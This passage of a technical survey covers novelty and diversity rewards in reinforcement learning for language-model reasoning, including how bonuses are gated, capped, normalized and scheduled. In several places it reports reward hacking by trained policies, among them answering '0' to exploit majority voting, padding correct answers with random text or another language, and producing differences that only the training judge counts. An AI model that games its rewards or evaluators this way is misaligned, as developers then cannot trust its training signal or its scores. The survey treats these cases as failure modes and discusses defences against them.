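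The gains in the table are not comparable with each other because the models, training data and number of attempts differ. They are also small in absolute terms, with the three AIME gains amounting to two or three problems each. With coin-flip counts, pass@k was slightly lower than with GRPO alone on three easier mathematics benchmarks, although average accuracy on a single attempt rose on all six benchmarks.

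On Spider, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pass@16 of 94.6% before any RL. GRPO reduced this to 82.9%, and adding the bonus restored only 2.7 of the 11.7 points lost. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.7% with GRPO, and to 78.0% with the bonus added.

These comparisons measure accuracy, entropy or behaviour within a response, not how many methods a model uses, so a rise in pass@k could come from new methods or from better execution of old ones. Whether any of these signals should be called curiosity is also disputed, as a later section explains.

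### Rewards for certainty

Some intrinsic rewards do the opposite and favour outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. They are appealing because they don't require known correct answers. In the simplest version, the program samples several responses and rewards those that give the most common answer.

Suppose five of eight rollouts on the divisibility problem answer 46 and three give the correct answer, 40. A majority vote gives the five wrong rollouts a reward of 1. Under GRPO, each wrong rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one gets −1.29, so the update strengthens the mistake. If five had answered 40, the update would have strengthened the correct answer. Majority voting reinforces the model's most common answer, which makes the model more reliable on problems it usually gets right and more consistently wrong on the others. A surprise bonus would tend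 to favour the minority answer in both cases, so it needs a verifier to separate useful exceptions from mistakes.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warn that a model can exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every problem. They try to prevent this by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. They divide each response into steps and calculate, after each step, how probable the model finds each final answer given in the group of responses. Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which its own answer is not the most probable, divided by the number of steps. If a ten-step response's own answer is the most probable at every step except 0, 1 and 4, its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4. On two benchmarks, correct responses had higher consistency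 and lower volatility than wrong ones.

The reward averages these measures over all responses with the same answer by treating each response as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, adding the vectors and taking the length of the result. For a single response, that length equals its consistency, so high volatility alone does not lower the reward. Volatility affects the reward only when it differs between responses with the same answer.

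A reward for consistency also discourages exploration within a response. In a response that first reaches 46 and then corrects it to 40, the model will probably favour the wrong answer for several steps, which lowers the score shared by every response that ends in 40. Zhang, Yao and colleagues partly offset this effect with a curiosity reward based on average surprise, similar to the one Dai and colleagues use. They need it because their method trains the model by comparing different answers, which is impossible if the model always gives the same one.

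The experiments started from instruction-tuned models. Without using any labels, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 63.6% to 68.2%, compared with 67.4% for GRPO with correct answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for GRPO. However, the method requires more computation, because the program has to score every candidate answer after every step. Eight responses of ten steps each, with four candidate answers, require 320 short evaluations per problem.

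These starting models already solved about half of the test problems or more, so their most common answers were often right. A base model can do much worse on hard problems. Before RL, only 1.5% of Qwen3-4B-Base's attempts at AIME 2024 were correct, and at that rate a reward for agreement would mostly reinforce wrong answers.

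## Novelty measured by comparing solutions with one another

A training program can also compare the rollouts for a problem with one another and reward those that differ from the rest. Which rollouts it rewards depends on whether it compares their wording, numerical summaries of their text, their final answers or their methods of solution. Here are three correct rollouts on the divisibility problem.

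- Rollout A: There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are in both lists, so the total is 27 + 13 = 40.
- Rollout B: Adding 33 and 19 counts each multiple of 15 twice, so subtract 12 to get 40.
- Rollout C: Each block of 15 holds six such numbers. Six blocks give 36, and four more make 40.

Solutions A and B use the same method, removing the overlap, but write it up differently. Solution C counts in blocks. The table shows the bonus each would earn. The embedding row uses assumed similarities of 0.95 between A and B and 0.80 between C and each of the others.

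| What the program compares | Bonus | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Share of four-word sequences found in no other rollout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedding | 1 minus the highest similarity to another rollout | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Final answer | 1/√(number of rollouts with that answer) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Method | Share of the other rollouts that use a different method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

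A bonus for novel wording rewards the paraphrase as much as the new method. A bonus for rare final answers cannot distinguish the three rollouts, and it would give a larger reward to a fourth rollout with the wrong answer 46. Comparing methods gives C a clear advantage, but it requires a way to recognize that A and B use the same method.

### Distance from remembered embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, with similar texts getting lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embeddings of the six most recent correct responses to each problem. A new correct response earns a bonus of 1 minus its highest similarity to any of these or to another correct response in its group, and a wrong response earns no bonus.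 The program adds the bonus after GRPO's normalization, a choice that the next section examines. Each problem also gets six rollouts, so newer responses can soon push a method out of the memory, and it can then count as new again.

When all six rollouts for a problem fail, none earns a bonus. The program then cuts the failed responses into partial solutions, picks one, and has the policy continue from it in a later batch. The update covers only the newly written tokens, so the policy does not learn to copy the opening. Suppose a tenth of the policy's openings lead to a correct answer 10% of the time and the rest never do. Six attempts from scratch would then include at least one success about 6% of the time, compared with 47% for six attempts from a good opening.

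It is difficult to find a good partial solution to restart from. Hu, Jia and colleagues choose the one with the lowest average token entropy, after smoothing the scores across similar partial solutions. They tested this on 600 partial solutions from 22 problems. Lower entropy was associated with more success, but the rank correlation was only −0.23, and they had picked this measure as the best of 21. The test also used problems that the model sometimes solved, whereas the restarts are used when a whole group of solutions has failed.

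They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps. They call it a base model, but Alibaba uses that name for the post-trained version and calls the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the experiment probably does not test RL without SFT. The table gives average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| GRPO with restarts | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with the novelty bonus | 51.1 | 70.6 |
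| GRPO with both | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Restarts alone lowered pass@16, perhaps because low entropy favours openings the model already writes with confidence. The bonus accounts for most of the gain. Together, restarts and the bonus raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 20 points, equivalent to six of the 30 problems. Gains on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, were much smaller, at 1.0 point for pass@1 and 2.6 for pass@16.

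Hu, Jia and colleagues also replaced the embeddings with other novelty signals while keeping the restarts. Pass@16 fell to 68.2% with a bonus for new four-word sequences and to 67.9% with a bonus for text to which the policy assigned low probability. They take this as a sign that embeddings capture different solution paths, but their direct evidence that responses became more varied is weaker. The diversity measure that improved most uses the same kind of embedding as the reward, so training raised it directly. A measure of shared wording between responses fell only from 82.8 to 80.6. Their embedding model also processes only the first 256 tokens of a text by default, so if they kept that setting, the bonus depended only on the beginning of each response.

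Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, use embeddings to encourage exploration within a single response. Their model first lists up to five short outlines of possible solutions, then selects one and follows it. A correct response earns a larger bonus the more its outlines differ. The model has to learn this format before RL can reward it, so training begins with SFT on examples written by a stronger model. Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 62.0% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for GRPO. That difference combines the effects of the SFT examples, the format and several rewards.

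### Rare strategies, as grouped by a larger model

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge to group the rollouts by method. The judge gets the problem and all eight rollouts in one prompt, with instructions to separate solutions only when their overall strategies differ. For example, two rollouts that solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with the quadratic formula belong in the same group even if one shows more steps, while a rollout that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 belongs in a different group.

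If f rollouts in the group share a strategy, the program multiplies the GRPO advantage of each by

w = 1/f^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Suppose seven of eight rollouts remove the overlap, one counts in blocks, and half of the eight are correct. GRPO's advantages are then +1 for correct rollouts and −1 for wrong ones. At full strength, the seven get +0.14 or −0.14, and the rollout that counts in blocks gets +1 if it is correct.

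However, if that rollout is wrong, it gets −1, seven times the penalty for a common mistake. This could discourage an unfamiliar method before the policy has learned to carry it out. The weights also have no effect when every rollout is correct, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero. For example, if the group contained only rollouts A, B and C, training would not favor C.

Hu, Wang and colleagues started from three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so none of their experiments is RL without SFT. They summarise each pass@k curve by its average value from k = 1 to a chosen maximum k. The figures below are for the Qwen2.5 model, with a maximum k of 256.

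| Benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | With strategy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| MedCaseReasoning, medicine | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

GRPO lowered the curve on three of the four benchmarks. The weights raised it above its starting level on two of those three, but only back to that level on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

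These figures do not show whether the model used more methods, so Hu, Wang and colleagues checked by hand. They collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merged those that shared an idea, and counted how many of the ideas appeared among the correct responses in 32 samples. The trained model covered as many ideas as the starting model on 16 problems and more on the other four. On one geometry problem, it used all five known ideas, while the starting model used two. This evidence is valuable because few studies of novelty rewards count methods, but it is weak. If training had no effect, all four differences would still favor the same model about one time in eight. The comparison also leaves out a model trained with plain GRPO, and the count misses any method that no human has written down.

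### A learned classifier of sameness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a smaller model to decide whether two responses are equivalent. Their method, Darling, measures a response's diversity as the share of the other rollouts that differ from it, as in the last row of the first table, and multiplies this share by the quality reward. If A, B and C form a group, their rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. Darling leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so C gets an advantage of +0.33 and the other two get −0.17 each, even though they are correct. The product therefore still has an effect when every answer is right, unlike the strategy weights.

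For general requests and creative writing, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs labelled by people, and a separate reward model supplied the quality score. They started from two instruction-tuned Llama models and trained them on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench (a test of variety), the win rate on general requests in AlpacaEval, and a rating for creative writing based on pairwise comparisons. GPT-4o judged the responses to general requests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing.

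| Starting model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate (%) | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 5.28 | 31.9 | 636 |
| | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 | 659 |
| | Darling | 5.49 | 55.2 | 905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None | 2.95 | 44.6 | 737 |
| | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3 | 1261 |
| | Darling | 4.26 | 80.4 | 1531 |

Before training, the larger model named Amazon all four times it was asked for one shop that sells leather wallets. After training with Darling, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. It also gave several reasons each time, although the user had asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning.

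The variety scores need some caution because the classifier in the reward was trained on the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring. The writing scores are more independent. Among models of similar rating, the model trained with Darling scored best on originality and avoiding cliché. But part of the quality gain came from leaving out the standard deviation, which alone raised the smaller model's win rate under GRPO from 48.7% to 52.6%, but its distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28.

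For mathematics, Li and colleagues started from base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, so these runs are RL without SFT. They trained the classifier on pairs of solutions labelled by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
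| GRPO with a four-word-sequence bonus | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Darling | 26.9 | 61.0 |

With the 14-billion-parameter model, Darling beat GRPO by 1.9 points at pass@1 and 10.2 at pass@128. This is the best evidence among these methods that a novelty reward helps a base model solve more problems. Li and colleagues use pass@128 to measure variety in mathematics, although it can rise without any new solution method.

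### Bonuses for rarely seen final answers

Whole solutions almost never repeat, but a mathematics problem usually has only a few plausible final answers, so repeated answers can be counted. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song et al., 2025) adapts the visit-count bonus from video games to these answers. The bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the policy has given that answer to the problem during training.

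Suppose the policy has given three different answers to the divisibility problem: 40 (49 times), 46 (36 times) and 52, the sum with nothing removed (once). The bonuses are 0.14, 0.17 and 1, respectively. The policy receives the bonus whether or not the answer is right, in addition to any reward for correctness.

Rewarding new wrong answers makes sense on a problem the policy has never solved, because every answer it keeps repeating is wrong and the correct one must be among those it has rarely or never tried. The bonus moves the policy away from a repeated mistake even when all rollouts fail, which a bonus restricted to correct answers cannot do. Once the policy has found the correct answer many times, the bonus for that answer almost disappears.

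A policy could exploit this bonus by reasoning as before and putting a random number at the end. Song and colleagues therefore leave the final answer out of the update, so the bonus changes only the probability of the reasoning before the answer. This removes the direct incentive to write a random number, but a policy could still learn to reason incorrectly in varied ways.

The bonus is the same for A, B and C, so it gives the model no incentive to find a second method once the answer is known. It also works only for tasks with short answers, because the counts for whole programs or proofs would stay near one.

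### Changing the objective without a bonus

A diversity bonus can also distort the training objective. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying reward by diversity can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always solves a problem the same way has a diversity of 0, so its average product is 0. A policy that is right half the time, and whose wrong responses count as different from its right ones, averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

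The objection is weaker for Darling on mathematics than this example suggests. Darling's update credits each rollout only with its own reward, which is always 0 for a wrong rollout, so a wrong rollout never scores higher than a correct one in the same group. The objection does apply to creative writing, where quality is a matter of degree. A response with a quality of 0.6 that resembles no other scores 0.6, while one with a quality of 0.9 that resembles half of the others scores 0.45.

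#### Rewarding the best of a set

The program can reward the policy for the best of K attempts instead of adding a bonus. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, this objective is pass@K. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) derives each rollout's advantage as the average best score over the sets of K rollouts that include it, minus the average best score over the sets that leave it out.

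With eight rollouts, one of them correct, and K = 2, every pair that includes the correct rollout has a best score of 1 and every other pair has 0, so the correct rollout's advantage is +1. A wrong rollout is in seven pairs, one of which contains the correct rollout, for an average of 0.14. Of the 21 pairs that leave it out, six contain the correct rollout, for an average of 0.29. Its advantage is the difference, −0.14. With four correct rollouts, the advantage is +0.29 for each correct rollout and −0.29 for each wrong one. With seven, all advantages are zero because every pair contains a correct answer. The objective thus directs training toward problems the policy rarely solves, much as Chen and colleagues' weights do.

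PKPO, an earlier method, has the same objective but never gives a negative advantage, which makes its updates noisier. Takashiro and colleagues compared it with their own method, using K = 2. Their method improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It also did better than GRPO at moderate and large k, though GRPO was competitive when k was very small.

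This objective does not reward variety for its own sake. All correct rollouts in a group get the same advantage, whatever their method. If one method always works, a policy that uses only that method gets the highest possible score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists when there is a single reward function.

Variety helps when the policy cannot tell which method will work. Suppose one method solves 60% of a set of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and nothing in the question shows which is needed. A policy judged on one attempt should always use the first method, which scores 60%. If the better of two attempts counts, always using the first method still scores 60%, but using the first 60% of the time and the second 40% scores 76%. As the policy learns to recognise which method a problem needs, mixing them stops helping.

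#### Treating the reward as uncertain

GX-Chen and colleagues build the uncertainty into the reward by using a collection of reward functions, each with a probability, instead of a single one. The program finds the best score in a set of responses under each function, then averages these best scores.

Suppose 60% of users want a short solution and 40% want a detailed one. By the same arithmetic as for the two methods, the best policy writes short solutions 60% of the time with sets of two responses and about 55% of the time with sets of three. Both parts of the objective are necessary. If the program averages the reward functions first, the best policy always writes short solutions. If it takes the best of a set under a single function that accepts either kind, the objective does not favour a mixture. The proof covers the simple case in which each reward function accepts exactly one response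 and no two accept the same one.

In one experiment, they trained on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary RL produced mostly responses of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the new objective produced responses in all four ranges without losing accuracy. In another experiment, they trained Gemma 2B with eight judges for each problem and did not reveal which judges had the right answer. With six, three or one of the eight correct, the method was more robust than ordinary RL and scored higher on unseen AIME problems. It is unclear from the name Gemma 2B whether training began from a base model.

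The solutions in the first experiment varied in length because length was what the reward functions scored differently. To get both C and A, someone would have to write one reward function for counting in blocks and another for removing the overlap. That requires a list of methods or a judge that can recognise them, and a diversity bonus has the same problem.

### Cost and disguised repetition

The table compares the added work for a group of eight rollouts, and what a policy could gain by changing only its phrasing.

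| Approach | Added work | Reliance on another model | Can rephrasing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | Embed every response and compare it with those in memory | Small general-purpose model | Yes, if it moves the embedding |
| Groups of strategies | A larger model reads all eight rollouts | Heavy | Yes, if the judge takes it for a new strategy |
| Classifier of sameness | Up to 28 pairwise comparisons | Classifier trained on labelled pairs | Yes, if the classifier is wrong |
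| Counts of final answers | A running tally | None | No, but a new wrong answer can |
| Best of a set | Arithmetic on existing scores | None | No |
| Several reward functions | Score each response under every function | Depends on the functions | Only if one of them pays for it |

Even small models can slow training. In the ExTra runs, restarts added 127 seconds to each training step and embeddings added about 200 more, while comparing four-word sequences took about 37 seconds. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, Hu, Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge from the same family and a second model to turn the judge's written answer into group labels. Darling does much of its computation in advance, when the large model labels the training pairs.

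Disguised repetition has occurred in practice. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in mathematics, the policy often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a policy that answered school word problems correctly and then added random text that made its responses look different. A correctness gate would not stop this, since the answer is right. When the researchers multiplied the diversity score by the similarity between the embeddings of the problem and the response, the policy added random text that was superficially related to the problem. This behavior did not appear in tasks where a reward model graded the whole response.

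Training can also exploit the mistakes of a judge that compares methods, though less easily. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tests this by rewarding variety of approach as judged by a Qwen model, then measuring that variety again with a GPT model not used in training. The experiment builds on *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers. The variety of approaches did not improve. The GPT judge reported more variety than the Qwen judge for models that had never trained against the Qwen judge, but less for every version that had, because the policy had learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted.

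This result matters for every method that relies on a model's judgment, and most directly for the strategy weights, since their judge is also a language model that groups solutions by approach. The count of human ideas on 20 AIME problems is some evidence that the weights avoided this problem, because it did not use the training judge's groups. Darling's variety scores are weaker evidence, because they come from a classifier very similar to the one in its reward.

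Where the possible methods are known, simple rules can replace some of the judgment. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models to write programs for industrial optimization problems and to name the strategy they use. Correct responses earn a higher reward when their strategy is rare in the group. A policy could earn this bonus by renaming its strategy without changing the program, so rule-based checks first compare the stated strategy with the content of the response. Such rules can confirm that a response uses a strategy someone has already described, but they help little with strategies nobody anticipated.

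## Adding a novelty bonus to the task reward

To combine a novelty bonus with the reward for correct answers, the designer of a training program has to decide which outputs can receive the bonus, how large it can get, whether to add it before or after GRPO's normalization, and how it changes during training. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a bonus that is small compared with the task reward can still control the update.

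### Which outputs qualify

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the program adds half of each output's novelty score to its reward. An ordinary correct solution to the divisibility problem with a novelty score of 0.2 gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. A page of random symbols with a score of 3 gets 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so training favours the random symbols. Novelty scores can be that high because surprise and prediction error have no fixed upper limit.

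A correctness gate removes this incentive. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use a reward of the form

correctness + λ × novelty × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong)

where λ sets the strength of the bonus. The ordinary solution still gets 1.1, but the random symbols get 0, and no value of λ can lift a wrong answer above a correct one. When Punjwani and Goldblum paid the bonus on every rollout, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage".

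*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same failure in a program that added rewards for several desired behaviours to the reward for correctness. At step 1302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The paper concludes that adjusting the weights only moves the exploit to another component, as long as any component rewards responses without a correct answer. Its remedy is a gate, which gives the additional rewards only when the answer is correct. A gate stops only exploits that involve wrong answers, so a policy can still solve the problem and then add random text, as in the example from the previous section.

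The gate also has a drawback, because it gives no bonus when every rollout fails. Some methods therefore give the bonus to wrong answers too. One example is the coin-flip bonus of Zhang, Li and colleagues, which needs a filter against repetition, needless code and rare characters that the policy writes only to earn the bonus. Training from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave an average accuracy of 40.5% with GRPO alone, 42.2% with the filtered bonus and 38.9% with the unfiltered bonus.

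A gate also depends on the accuracy of its verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a verifier that accepts a share p of outputs, of which a share q are wrong, so that true correctness is p(1 − q). If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, correctness falls from 42% to 40%. In the paper's experiments with a neural policy, the outcome depended on the initial q. When it was 0.5, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout. When it was 0.3, both rose for a while before correctness fell, and when it was 0.1, both kept rising. A gated novelty bonus would increase the reward for accepted mistakes, especially those that look unusual.

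### How large the bonus may be

Dai and colleagues have no gate, but they cap their perplexity bonus at a fraction of the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here B is the response's average surprise, α rescales it, and ω is a weight that changes during training. They set κ to 3 and α to 1. With a task reward of 1 or −1 and ω = 1, correct answers get between 1 and 1.33 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67, so the bonus can never turn a penalty into a reward. However, every response with an average surprise above a third of a nat gets the same bonus. If the verifier gave wrong answers 0 instead of −1, their cap would also be 0, and only correct answers could receive a bonus.

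The cap limits the reward but not the advantage. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, and seven have a bonus of 0.1 while one has 0.3. The rewards are −0.9 seven times and −0.7 once. After GRPO's normalization, the rollout with the larger bonus gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get. This may help a stuck policy try new approaches, but it reinforces incoherent text just as strongly.

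*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines this effect in language-model agents trained with GRPO and given a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the extra reward accounted for most of the remaining differences in reward, and normalization enlarged these differences until they dominated the advantage. Training collapsed at every setting when the scale of the extra reward was varied over a tenfold range, with final results of 1% or lower.

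Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by capping how much the bonus can change the advantage. They standardise the novelty bonus within the group, set negative values to zero, and multiply by a coefficient of at most 0.4 before adding it to the task advantage. The cap limits this addition to half the magnitude of the task advantage. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, each wrong one has a task advantage of −0.58. With a coefficient of 0.4, a standardised bonus of 2 would lift this to +0.22, but the cap stops it at −0.29, so training still discourages the rollout. If all eight rollouts have the same result, the task advantage is zero and so is the cap. The bonus therefore has no effect on problems the policy always fails, and doesn't reward finding a second solution to problems it always solves.

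### Before or after normalization

Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and one of them earns a novelty bonus of 0.5. If the program adds the bonus before normalizing, the novel rollout has a reward of 1.5 and the other seven have 1, with a mean of 1.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.165. After normalization, the novel rollout gets (1.5 − 1.0625)/0.165 = +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If the program normalizes the task rewards first, they all become zero, and adding the bonus gives the novel rollout +0.5. The table also shows a group with only four correct rollouts, one of them novel.

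| Group | Rollout | Bonus added before | Bonus added after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correct | Novel | +2.65 | +0.50 |
| | Other seven | −0.38 | 0 |
| Four correct | Novel | +1.61 | +1.50 |
| | Other three correct | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| | Four wrong | −0.96 | −1.00 |

In the first group, adding the bonus early makes training discourage seven correct answers as strongly as it would discourage wrong ones in a group with a single success. Any bonus, even 0.01, would give the same +2.65 and −0.38, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator. In the second group, the two placements give nearly the same result. A designer who tunes the bonus weight on problems of medium difficulty could therefore miss its effect once the policy has learned to solve them.

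Hu, Jia and colleagues add the ExTra novelty bonus after normalization for this reason. The coefficient then always equals the extra advantage that a completely novel correct answer receives. In runs that started from the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and all used restarts from partial solutions, average pass@16 was 65.2% without the bonus, 68.2% with a coefficient of 0.5, 73.2% with 1.0 and 60.9% with 5.0. At 5.0, a correct answer with a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest neighbour gains a full point of advantage, as much as it would get for being correct when half the group succeeds. They justify adding the bonus after normalization algebraically. Their ablations vary the coefficient and the novelty signal, but not where the bonus is added.

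A third option is to normalize each reward separately and then add the results, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes for training with several rewards. Adding the rewards before normalizing can hide how many of them a rollout received. If one rollout of a pair receives nothing and the other receives one of two rewards, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the other had received both. With separate normalization, the second case gives −2 and +2. *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains Qwen2.5-1.5B on rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers, notes that adding first also lets the reward that varies more dominate, in proportion to the ratio of the standard deviations.

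Separate normalization does not solve the problem in the group of eight correct answers. The correctness reward contributes zero to every rollout's advantage, and the normalized bonus again contributes +2.65 or −0.38, multiplied by its weight. Familiar correct answers still receive a negative advantage.

The bonus may still need some normalization. *RLeXplore* (2024) found that agents in video games failed to explore with almost all intrinsic rewards without normalization, because the scale of these rewards is arbitrary and drifts during training. Hu, Jia and colleagues don't need it because their bonus is based on cosine similarity and stays between 0 and 1 in their runs, but a prediction error has no such range.

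### How the bonus declines

Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for their perplexity bonus, all in 300-step runs from the base model Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Weight of the bonus | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 41.9 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Linear decline | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Cosine decline | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| Full strength, then abrupt removal | 50.6 | 48.5 |

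A constant bonus did not improve average accuracy, and pass@16 fell on both AIME sets. Entropy kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues conclude that exploration should be strong early and then stop, so that the policy can learn to use what it has found consistently. The ranking of the schedules fits this explanation, but one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows are not reliable.

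A bonus may also shrink without a schedule. Dai and colleagues kept the weight constant for their bonus based on disagreement among value heads, and the disagreement declined as training went on. A bonus based on visit counts should also shrink without a schedule, but Zhang, Li and colleagues use one anyway. Their coefficient rises for ten steps and then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its maximum at step 200. Their GRPO run ended at step 120, when the coefficient was still at about 44% of its peak, so a gain does not seem to require removing the bonus almost completely.

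### Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum doubt that any of these adjustments is enough. A reward for mathematics tests only a small part of what a language model can do. The model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward, so the reward can't detect or repair such damage. They conclude that people should use a different model from the one that explores, and they call their procedure Exploration-Distillation.

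The method uses two copies of the same starting model. It trains the explorer with a gated novelty bonus and λ = 0.5. Novelty is an RND score computed from hidden states in three layers, averaged over the whole response. The RL algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the drift penalty, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and replaces groups in which every rollout has the same result.

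The program then selects the explorer's solutions that have a correct final answer, end within the token limit and contain no repetition loops. It keeps only the shortest of these for each problem, and at most 500 in total. It fine-tunes the student, the second copy, on these solutions for two epochs and then trains the student using DAPO, with correctness as the only reward.

In the full method, several explorers run in parallel each round, and the resulting student becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers and student. Over four rounds, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Each version uses 300 RL updates in total, 200 for explorers and 100 for students, so adding rounds makes each one shorter. With three explorers and four rounds, each explorer gets only 16 or 17 updates per round.

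The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 |
| Exploration-Distillation, full | 51.8 | 83.0 |

The order was the same for Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B-Instruct. In all three cases, the direct bonus lowered pass@1 by about half a point compared with DAPO, while the full method raised it by four to six points. The direct bonus still scored below DAPO on average when Punjwani and Goldblum varied λ from 0.25 to 2 and repeated the training with three random seeds.

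None of these experiments is RL without SFT. Punjwani and Goldblum call the starting models "base models", but the two Qwen3 models were distilled from larger models that had been through RL, and the Ministral model had been through instruction tuning and preference training. The student also undergoes SFT in every round, on solutions written by a sibling model rather than by people. A true base model might respond differently, since it has more room to improve through RL and fewer trained habits that could be lost.

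#### What the ablations separate

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.1% with DAPO. Fine-tuning it on explorer solutions gave 49.8% with unfiltered solutions followed by RL, 49.8% with filtered solutions and no RL, and 52.8% with filtered solutions followed by RL. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, random variation in sampling alone can shift a score by about a point, so the first three results are indistinguishable and the fourth is probably better. Averaged over the five benchmarks, three explorers scored about the same as one when the program kept all their correct solutions (48.95% against 48.93%), and reached 49.5% with the quality filter.

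The choice of novelty signal mattered less. With one round, the mean was 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with an elliptical bonus and 47.4% with distance from the nearest earlier solutions. All three beat ordinary DAPO.

The published tables don't include a more important comparison, the whole procedure with the novelty bonus set to zero. Filtering a model's own solutions, fine-tuning on the shortest and restarting RL could help even if the explorer were an ordinary DAPO model. The student was also trained at a fifth of the learning rate used for the explorers and the DAPO baselines, which could by itself reduce damage to other abilities. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the procedure as a whole works than that novelty made it work.

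The measurements of variety give that claim some indirect support. Punjwani and Goldblum grouped solutions with the classifier from Darling, which they did not use in their reward. On AIME 2024, they found roughly six different approaches in 64 attempts after DAPO and nine after the full method (0.096 and 0.143 per attempt).

#### Damage outside the reward

Punjwani and Goldblum also tested general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following. DAPO with the direct bonus scored below the untrained starting model on these tests, though it had improved at mathematics, while the student avoided this decline. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest and speculate that larger runs would produce bigger ones, but nobody has tested this yet.

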